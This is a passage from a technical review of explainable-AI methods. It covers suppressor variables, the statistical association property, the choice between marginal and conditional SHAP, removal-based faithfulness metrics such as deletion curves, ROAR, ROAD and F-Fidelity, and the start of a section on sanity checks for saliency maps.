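Haufe and colleagues give age as a realistic candidate for a suppressor variable. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, though, so a good model corrects the reading for the patient's age. Lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. Nobody seems to know how common strong suppressors are in practice. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built a synthetic benchmark around suppressors in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They say the size of the effect is hard to estimate and expect it to differ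 considerably between fields.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues say that a feature attribution method has the statistical association property (SAP) if any feature to which it gives non-zero importance is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here eⱼ is the importance of feature j (which must be statistically significant if the scores are estimates), and the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". The implication runs only from importance to association, so a method can satisfy the SAP while missing associated features, even if it scores every feature zero. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the SAP necessary but not sufficient for the uses they have in mind.

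Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what a range of methods return on Example A. SHAP appears twice in the table because there are two ways to fill in the features that it treats as unknown. The marginal version draws them from their overall distribution, ignoring the known features, while the conditional version draws them from the values that usually accompany the known ones. The first three rows are for the case just described, and the others are averages over all cases. (The published formulas for integrated gradients and the pattern method contain slips, which these figures correct.)

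| Method or measure | X₁ (informative) | X₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), and marginal SHAP | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping (rise in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern (covariance with the model's output) | 0.91 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model is its weights. LIME approximates the model with another linear model, so it recovers the same weights up to scale. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a reference value. None of these calculations uses the target or the correlation between X₁ and X₂, so they cannot distinguish a suppressor from an informative feature.

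Conditional SHAP uses the correlation but still credits X₂. Knowing X₂ alone does not change the expected output, but adding X₂ once X₁ is known does, because X₂ shows how much of X₁ is noise. The Shapley average includes both cases. The pattern method computes each feature's covariance with the model's output separately. For X₂ this covariance is exactly zero, because the model has removed the noise that X₁ and X₂ share.

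Pixel flipping is on the list although it measures faithfulness. It works like comprehensiveness but records the fall in the model's performance instead of its confidence. In the linear case, removing X₂ by setting its weight to zero raises the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48, because nothing then cancels the noise in X₁. An explanation that highlights the suppressor will therefore look faithful, so a good deletion score is no evidence that a method has the SAP.

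### What fails for each purpose

People commonly use attributions to check a model, make scientific discoveries and choose interventions. Haufe and colleagues argue that all three uses presuppose the SAP.

In model checking, the danger is that someone rejects or "repairs" a sound model. Suppose that the normal level of a diagnostic marker differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, and an attribution will highlight sex as a feature. Haufe and colleagues' Example B is a simple version of this case, with X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂ independent of Y. The best model gives each feature a weight of 1, so its output X₁ + X₂ equals Y. If X₂ stands for sex, the predictions are statistically independent of sex even though the formula contains it.

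Whether such a model is fair depends on the definition of fairness. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) matches fairness criteria to different meanings of "irrelevant". Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, and the model in Example B satisfies it. The paper interprets individual fairness as requiring that the prediction function not respond to the attribute, and the model fails this criterion. Dropping X₂ and predicting from X₁ alone reverses both results. An auditor who removed sex because a heatmap had flagged it would therefore make the predictions statistically dependent on sex, which they were not in the original model.

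Watermarks in images can cause a similar confusion. If a watermark is more common in one class, a model may use it as a shortcut and fail on new data. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a watermark that acts purely as a suppressor can also receive high importance, and attributions alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper's models trained on images where the watermark did not predict the class performed just as well on images without it. Comparing how often the watermark occurs in each class would be a more direct check for a shortcut than a heatmap.

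In scientific discovery, an explanation can lead to a false finding. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine patients who eat breakfast before a glucose test. The reading is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate intake + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is then 93% after an intake of 35, 21% after 60 and 0.5% after 85, because a large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. Shapley values correctly reflect this pattern and give high intake a negative score. A careless reader could take that to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, although intake and diabetes are independent in these data.

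Some features that an explanation highlights do not improve the model's predictions. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear model to simulated data in which x₂ was an almost exact copy of x₁ and neither had any connection with the target. The fitted model explained 99.7% of the variance in test data and contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. These almost cancel out for any real case, but permutation importance rated both features as relevant because it shuffles one feature at a time, which broke the match between them.

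The SAP is not enough to guide interventions. In Examples A and B, X₁ is strongly associated with Y because Y is a cause of X₁, but changing X₁ or X₂ does not change Y. Similarly, treating a symptom may change a model's output without changing the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude that recommendations to change such features are useful only for changing the model's output.

They add that in Example B, intervening on X₂ would not change even the output. This is true if X₁ responds to the change. Raising X₂ by 1 in the world then lowers X₁ by 1, so the sum stays the same. But if someone edits only the number entered for X₂, the output rises by 1.

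### The case for describing the model

The main reply to this criticism is that editing an input differs from changing the world. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the real features of a person or object from the values fed into an algorithm. Those values cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. An input's contribution should therefore be measured by setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs at their usual distribution, as marginal SHAP does. On this view, the suppressor's score of 0.71 is correct, because replacing x₂ = −1.0 with its average of 0 would move the model's score from 0.57 to −0.14 and reverse the prediction.

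Janzing and colleagues show that conditional Shapley values can misdescribe a model. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let X₁ and X₂ always be equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At (1, 1), conditional Shapley values give X₂ a score of 0.25, although the function never uses it. Marginal values give it 0. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already noticed the problem and proposed an axiom called Dummy, which requires an unused feature to get a score of zero.

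Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, gave the debate its name and argued that the choice depends on the application. They used lending as an example of when to be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. It illustrates what the marginal version measures but is not independent evidence for it.

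Their example for being true to the data is more informative. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because conditional values share credit among correlated genes, including ones the model had dropped. But marginal values did about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory computation for the conditional values took six hours.

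Neither side of this debate fully matches Haufe and colleagues' criticism. They ask for features associated with the target, and conditional SHAP does not guarantee this, since it gives the suppressor a score of 0.37. A non-zero conditional value also does not guarantee that the model uses the feature. It means that the feature carries information about the model's output, perhaps only in combination with other features. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through correlated ones. But switching from one version of SHAP to the other is not enough to obtain the SAP.

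The reply seems to answer the charge that the methods are simply wrong. Raskutti and colleagues prove that integrated gradients gives a feature a score of zero if the function does not depend on it along the path from the baseline to the input. A non-zero score therefore shows that the function does depend on the feature, although a zero score does not rule this out, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. So Haufe and colleagues' claim that popular methods cannot reliably answer relevant questions about models is too strong when the question is whether the function responds to an input.

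However, it does not justify the three uses. In their benchmark paper, Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but object that changing one feature alone produces inputs the model would never receive in normal use. Haufe and colleagues add that the same weights can do different things depending on the data. Weights of 1 and 1 cancel noise in Example B, but they would combine two separate pieces of evidence if the features were independent and both informative. The model is the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them from a description of the model alone.

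The SAP also has a weakness when features are informative only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each feature alone is independent of Y, but together they determine it. A method with the SAP would have to give both zero importance, even for a model that is always right. This is awkward for scientific discovery, since Haufe and colleagues themselves give a complex interaction among genes as an example of what people hope to find. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

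Their alternative, cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but replaces observing the other features with intervening on them:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Here do(S) means setting the features in S to fixed values and cutting them off from their usual causes. If someone could set a patient's glucose level directly, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate for breakfast would reveal nothing about whether they had diabetes. The method therefore gives carbohydrate intake zero importance, while still giving some to both coin flips. However, the user needs a causal diagram, which observational data cannot in general provide.

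Other recent work changes the options without settling the dispute. *RelShap* (2026) computes Shapley values using only feature combinations that the source database allows, which avoids impossible inputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses cases where the evaluator has a model's predictions but cannot query the model, so an explanation true to the model is unavailable. Raskutti and colleagues reject the search for one correct definition of importance and advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same definition.

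### Choosing the claim and checking the data

Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on the order in which researchers work. They usually design an algorithm first and then demonstrate it on selected datasets, without defining which features it ought to highlight. LIME is one of their examples: its inventors never say what the correct features would be, so the algorithm itself defines importance. Haufe and colleagues propose six steps instead:

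1. Find out what information the users and other stakeholders need.
2. Turn those needs into a formal problem with stated requirements.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with known correct explanations.
6. Only then improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

Haufe and colleagues cite algorithmic recourse, the search for the smallest changes that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, as an example of a properly defined problem. Karimi and colleagues formulated it as an optimisation over a causal model of the data. This let them prove that solving it in general requires perfect knowledge of that causal model, which is rarely available in practice. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can show that a formal definition captures what the stakeholders wanted.

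Someone evaluating an existing method can apply the first two steps straight away, by matching the intended use to a claim.

| Intended use | Claim it needs | Suitable evidence | What one must know about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decision, or finding unused inputs | The function responds to this input | Gradients, integrated gradients, marginal SHAP | A sensible reference value, and whether the altered inputs are realistic |
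| Checking for demographic parity | Predictions are independent of the attribute | A direct test of predictions against the attribute | The attribute for a representative sample |
| Finding markers of a disease | The feature alone is associated with the target | Pattern, or a model fitted to that feature only | A representative sample, and whether features might matter only in combination |
| Deciding whether to stop collecting a measurement | The feature adds information to the others | Refitting the model without it | Which other features will remain available |
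| Deciding what to change in the world | Changing the feature changes the target | An experiment or a causal analysis | The causal structure, or random assignment of the feature |

The third and fourth rows give opposite answers for a suppressor. In Example A, a model fitted to X₂ alone does no better than guessing, but refitting without X₂ makes the predictions worse. Both results are correct, because X₂ is useless as a marker on its own but still worth collecting. Ewald and colleagues work out when such results support conclusions about the data. If refitting without a feature increases the error, the feature adds information about the target, as long as both models are the best possible under squared-error or cross-entropy loss. An unchanged error shows that the feature adds nothing only if both models are the best possible under cross-entropy loss. Real models only approximate these conditions.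 Ewald and colleagues also point out that direct statistical tests of independence can answer the same questions, so someone interested only in the data may not need an explanation method.

Refitting the model without a feature is a poor guide to the other rows. If two features are exact copies and the model averages them, removing either one and refitting doesn't worsen predictions, although the original model uses both. If X affects Y only through M, adding X to a model that already has M doesn't improve predictions, yet changing X would change Y. Raskutti and colleagues use both cases to distinguish the meanings of "irrelevant". They also prove that association and causal effect coincide when the feature's values were assigned at random, as in a trial. Attributions computed from data without random assignment have no such guarantee, and Sarpong and Commey note that authors rarely state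 the assumptions that would justify a causal interpretation.

The adverse action notices from the previous section belong in the first row because they must name factors that the lender scored. If a suppressor was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice therefore has to include it. Advice on how to become less likely to default belongs in the last row, and the lender cannot derive it from the same attribution.

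## Measuring faithfulness by removing features

The obvious way to test an explanation that attributes a model's output to certain features is to remove those features and run the model again. Comprehensiveness does this for one set of features. Deletion and insertion curves do it for many sets of increasing size, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many features count as important. But most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so evaluators have to replace what they remove, and their choice of replacement can determine which explanation method scores best.

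### How the curves work

Computing a deletion curve for one input takes five steps:

1. Run the explanation method and rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few per cent, with baseline values.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Replace the next features as well, and continue until only baseline values are left.
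5. Plot the recorded outputs and take the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the highest-ranked features first. The output should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, a study of how replacement values affect these scores, write both as sums. Let u₁, …, u_d be the features in order of importance, f the model's output, and Π(x, S) the input x with the features in S replaced. Then

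$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x,\{u_1,\dots,u_i\})\big) \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x,\{u_{i+1},\dots,u_d\})\big)$$

Each term of the first sum tests the same claim as comprehensiveness, at a different cut-off, and each term of the second tests the same claim as sufficiency.

The evaluator still has several choices to make:

- The baseline. Common choices for images are black, the average colour of the dataset, and random noise.
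- The step size. Features replaced in the same step share one point on the curve, so their order among themselves doesn't count. The formulas above replace one feature at a time, while *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses 20 steps of 5% of the tokens.
- The recorded output. It can be a probability, a logit (the raw class score before conversion to a probability), or whether the predicted class has changed.
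- The aggregation. One can average the areas over many inputs, or plot the model's accuracy on the whole dataset as a single curve.
- The normalisation. One can rescale each curve so that the original output counts as 1 and the output on the empty input as 0. This doesn't change the order of methods on a single input if the original output is the higher of the two, but it changes how much each input counts in an average. Inputs whose two endpoints are close together can dominate it.

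Even whether a higher or lower score is better depends on these choices. The language-model paper records how often the predicted class flips, so better explanations have a larger deletion area and a smaller insertion area. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for documenting a metric and fill one in for deletion area. In their example, high scores are good, the opposite of the definition above. Anyone reporting a deletion score should therefore state which direction is better, as well as the baseline.

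### Why the baseline can reverse a ranking

The model f = x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 9 at the point (6, 1). With zero as the baseline, removing x₁ lowers the output by 6 and removing x₂ lowers it by 3. With (5.5, 0) as the baseline, removing x₁ lowers the output by only 0.5, while removing x₂ still lowers it by 3.

| Baseline | Removed first | Outputs along the deletion curve | Mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
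| (0, 0) | x₁ | 9, 3, 0 | 4.00 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ | 9, 6, 0 | 5.00 |
| (5.5, 0) | x₁ | 9, 8.5, 5.5 | 7.67 |
| (5.5, 0) | x₂ | 9, 6, 5.5 | 6.83 |

The correct ranking reverses, although the model and the input are the same. The ranking under insertion reverses too. Gradient saliency gives the scores (1, 3), so it ranks x₂ first. Integrated gradients computed from zero gives (6, 3), so it ranks x₁ first and does better than gradient saliency under the zero baseline but worse under the other.

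As with the lender's reference profile, changing the baseline changes the question. The first baseline compares the input with one where both features are zero, and the second compares it with one where x₁ is 5.5, which might be its usual value.

For any linear model with weights w and a fixed baseline b, removing feature i by replacing it with bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Integrated gradients gives the feature the same score when it uses b as its baseline. Replacing removed features with zeros therefore favours methods that also use a zero baseline, and an evaluator could choose the baseline to favour a particular method.

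Picard and colleagues prove two results of this kind for linear models. With a zero baseline, any method that ranks the features by xᵢwᵢ, from largest to smallest, gets the lowest possible deletion score. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which scores a feature by averaging the model's output over random masks that keep it) all produce this ranking. The feature removed first is missing from all d recorded outputs, the second from d − 1 of them, and so on, so removing the largest contributions first minimises the score. The same methods are also optimal for insertion.

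Their second result concerns a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. They conclude that gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are optimal for this baseline, but the printed proof has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so in the example above it raises the expected output by 1.5 when added to x₂ and by 0.5 when added to x₁. Perturbing x₁ first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. The result would hold if the noise were subtracted. Their broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because the effect of added noise depends only on the feature's weight, while the effect of setting a feature to zero also depends on its value.

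### Tests on an image classifier

Picard and colleagues tested how much this matters for a real network by ranking more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They tried 11 baselines, which filled the removed pixels with noise or a single colour, shuffled pixels, or scrambled the wave patterns that make up the image. The deletion ranking changed so much from one baseline to another that they consider it unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking was much more stable.

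A stable ranking can still be invalid. An image with half its pixels blacked out is out of distribution, or unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output on it may be poor evidence of which pixels mattered in the original. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar.

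Insertion starts with an image containing only the baseline. At every step, Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, insertion accumulated 80% of its score on images that were mostly out of distribution, while deletion did so on images that were mostly in distribution. They infer that insertion favours methods that bring the image back into distribution in the fewest steps, regardless of the baseline. The measurement shows where the score comes from, but it does not prove that this is why insertion's ranking is stable across baselines. That stability also may not carry over to other models. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the insertion ranking depended more on the baseline than on the ResNet50.

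Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, give more direct evidence that insertion can mislead. They identified the internal channels whose removal cut the network's confidence in the original photograph to less than half, then switched off the same channels while computing the insertion curve. Heatmaps optimised directly for insertion kept about 80% of their score, so the network was mostly reaching its prediction without the channels it had relied on for the original photograph. These heatmaps are an extreme case, but they show that a high insertion score is possible without the original computation.

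Combining the two curves doesn't remove the problem either. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found that this gave more consistent rankings. When Picard and colleagues repeated this with 10 baselines and 12 methods, the ranking still depended on the baseline. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's baselines, none of which removed much information.

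### Removing information while staying in distribution

Picard and colleagues say a baseline should remove the information in the region it covers while keeping the image close to the training distribution. They measure information removal by how far the model's logits fall, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the fixed baselines they tested, those that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution.

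This trade-off may be partly a product of the measurements. A class's logit can fall because the evidence for that class is gone or because the image confuses the network, and Hooker and colleagues' experiment shows that the second effect can be very large. A baseline that confuses the network without removing the evidence would seem to remove information well but stay in distribution poorly.

Even a completely blank image can contain evidence from the model's point of view. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images consisting only of a baseline, it confidently assigned several of them to a class. Their proposed solution is a baseline made for each model. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength r and a phase φ. They fix the strengths at the dataset's average, which keeps the image somewhat natural, and adjust the phases to make the activations in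 the model's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\, \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here f_ℓ is the model up to that layer, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image. If the activations are all zero, the last layer's output depends only on its constant terms. The resulting images looked very different across models, which supports the idea that no single image is empty for all of them.

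This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the fixed ones, but that is limited evidence for it, because driving the activations to zero tends to lower the logits, so the baseline partly optimises one of the two measures used to judge it. Neither measure shows whether the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct. The last layer's constant terms can still favour some classes, and the optimisation may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.

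A more natural-looking option is to have a generative model fill the gap with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. Picard and colleagues object to this, using the well-known example of a classifier that recognises a canine by the snow behind it. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, so deletion removes the snow first. The rest of the image still looks like a winter scene, so the inpainting model paints the snow back in. The classifier's output hardly changes, and the correct explanation gets a poor score. If deletion instead removes the animal, the inpainting model may fill the space with more snow and strengthen the evidence for the classifier's prediction. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one led to almost the same reconstruction, so they would have received similar deletion scores. Picard and colleagues leave open the possibility that better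 generative models will solve this.

Tabular data has a similar problem. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied a deletion test to 32 datasets by treating each column like a pixel and replacing the columns one by one. They encoded each categorical field as several yes/no columns. Changing the only "yes" to "no" leaves the record without a category for that field, which never happens in the training data.

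### Retraining the model after removal

Other repairs change the model instead of the filling. The first influential one was ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in the same paper. For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measured their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the method. On three photograph datasets, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and the related method guided backpropagation did no better than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

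The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the explanations described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This reply is weaker when accuracy does not fall. In the earlier example of two identical features, a retrained model can use the copy of a removed column, so a correct explanation may score no better than one that names an irrelevant column. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, rather than which features the original model uses.

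The same confusion affects the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to validate ROAR. It has 16 features, all of which share a common source of noise, but only four carry any signal. In what they call the worst possible ranking, the 12 features without signal come first. When features were removed in this order, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until the informative features began to be removed. They take this as a success for ROAR. But the 12 features are suppressors, which the original model uses to cancel the shared noise. The ranking is therefore not the worst possible description of that model, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected the model's use of these features.

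A separate problem is that the shape of the removed region can give away the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high and the good explanation looks bad. In information-theoretic terms, with C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the altered image,

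$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The evaluator wants only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third offsets it, but disappears if the network can tell from the image which pixels are missing, as it easily can when they all have the same colour.

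Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the masks from one explanation method, without pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the missing pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

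Rong and colleagues compared how eight explanation methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, which means no agreement. With the new filling, it was 0.61. The new filling also meant that the rankings hardly depended on retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the retrained and original networks for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which reduced the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, the test also uses the model being explained, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

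Agreement between the two orders is encouraging, but it doesn't prove validity, because both could share an error. Perfect agreement isn't the goal either, since the orders test different claims, a point Rong and colleagues make about the inconsistencies that remained. The filling also has a milder version of the inpainting problem, because averaging the neighbours of a missing patch of snow produces more snow.

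*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heatmaps. Smoothing the heatmaps with a standard blur, which uses no information about the image or the model, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Such a blur cannot add information about the model, so the paper concludes that a better score does not by itself mean a more informative explanation.

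This argument is not conclusive, because blurring could also remove noise from a heatmap and so improve the pixel ranking that the test uses. Their comparison of two random rankings avoids this problem. On a dataset of bird photographs, they removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the model, but accuracy after retraining was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. A method can therefore gain a large advantage under ROAR just by highlighting compact regions, because removing them destroys more of the image's content than removing scattered pixels does.

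### Preparing the model for missing features

Training a model on incomplete inputs can keep them in distribution when an evaluator later removes features. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to predict hidden words, on texts with some tokens masked. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were now in distribution. The evaluator can then explain, test and deploy the same model, which avoids the objection to ROAR. However, this fine-tuning has to be planned before deployment, because an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use the approach without changing the model under audit.

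*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is designed for existing models. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, up to a fixed share β of the input. Because the features are chosen at random, the pattern of removal cannot reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method. To test an explanation, the evaluator removes a random part of its top-ranked features, never more than β of the input, and records how far accuracy falls. A second score does the same with the low-ranked features, whose removal should have little effect on accuracy.

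Zheng and colleagues tested the metric on explanations whose correct order they could assume. They replaced growing proportions of one method's heatmaps with noise, from 0% to 100%, giving six versions of decreasing quality. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order for Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, when the important pixels were removed. R-Fidelity uses the same random removal but no fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 is a perfect ranking, and +1 is an exactly reversed one.

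| Metric | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR rated pure noise as nearly the best explanation, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to information leakage and possible training problems. F-Fidelity was the only one of the four metrics to get the order mostly right on both datasets. When the test removed the unimportant pixels instead, all four recovered the order perfectly on both. The test can reveal gross failures, but it assumes only that noise makes an explanation worse, so it doesn't show that F-Fidelity would correctly rank two reasonable methods.

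The objection about changing the model also applies to F-Fidelity, though less strongly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *ICE* that F-Fidelity measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the deployed model. Fine-tuning on inputs with randomly removed features may also make the copy rely on several redundant cues where the original relied on one. The copy starts from the original's parameters, so it probably stays closer to the original than a network trained from scratch would, but an evaluator should check that the two agree on unaltered inputs.

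### Keeping the model and varying the replacement

Basu and Chakraborty test explanations without changing the model. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and try both deleting the rest and replacing them with words drawn from other texts in the dataset. They then repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so chance would give 50%. This comparison matters because removing almost anything damages the output, so a raw score cannot distinguish a good selection from an arbitrary one.

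They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. In the most extreme case, attention scores for a Llama 3.2 model on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same explanation would look very good with one method and worse than random with the other. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two rates were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Deletion usually gave the higher rate on short texts. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher rate for most models, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a very unnatural fragment.

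Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty's term for these explanations, "anti-faithful", seems too strong for most of them, because all but two had win rates above 40%, and an explanation no better than chance would fall below 50% about half the time.

Replacing words with random ones also has flaws. The new words can carry evidence for a class, and filtering out the most obvious ones only reduces this risk. Basu and Chakraborty describe the resulting text as closer to the training distribution than text with words deleted, but their example turns a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not normal English. Deletion and replacement could therefore agree and both be wrong. When they disagree, Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and using the gap between them to measure how uncertain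 the verdict is.

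## Testing whether a metric can be trusted

Removal tests can disagree, or agree and both be wrong, so an evaluator needs evidence about the test as well as the explanation. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare against, so they make a change that should affect the result, or one that should not, and check whether the result changes. They first used these checks to reject explanation methods and later applied them to the metrics themselves.

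### Randomising the model's parameters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts by comparing heatmaps from explanation methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. The edge detector uses no model and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like the heatmaps from some explanation methods. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake an outline of the object for an explanation of the network's reasoning.

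Their best-known test, model parameter randomisation, checks that an explanation changes when random numbers replace the network's parameters. It has four steps:

1. Compute the explanation for the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random values and compute the explanation again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
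4. At each stage, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores (with and without their signs) and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those for a network trained on the correct labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not show anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

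They ran the tests on a classifier of ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

| Method | After randomising the parameters | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |
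| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |

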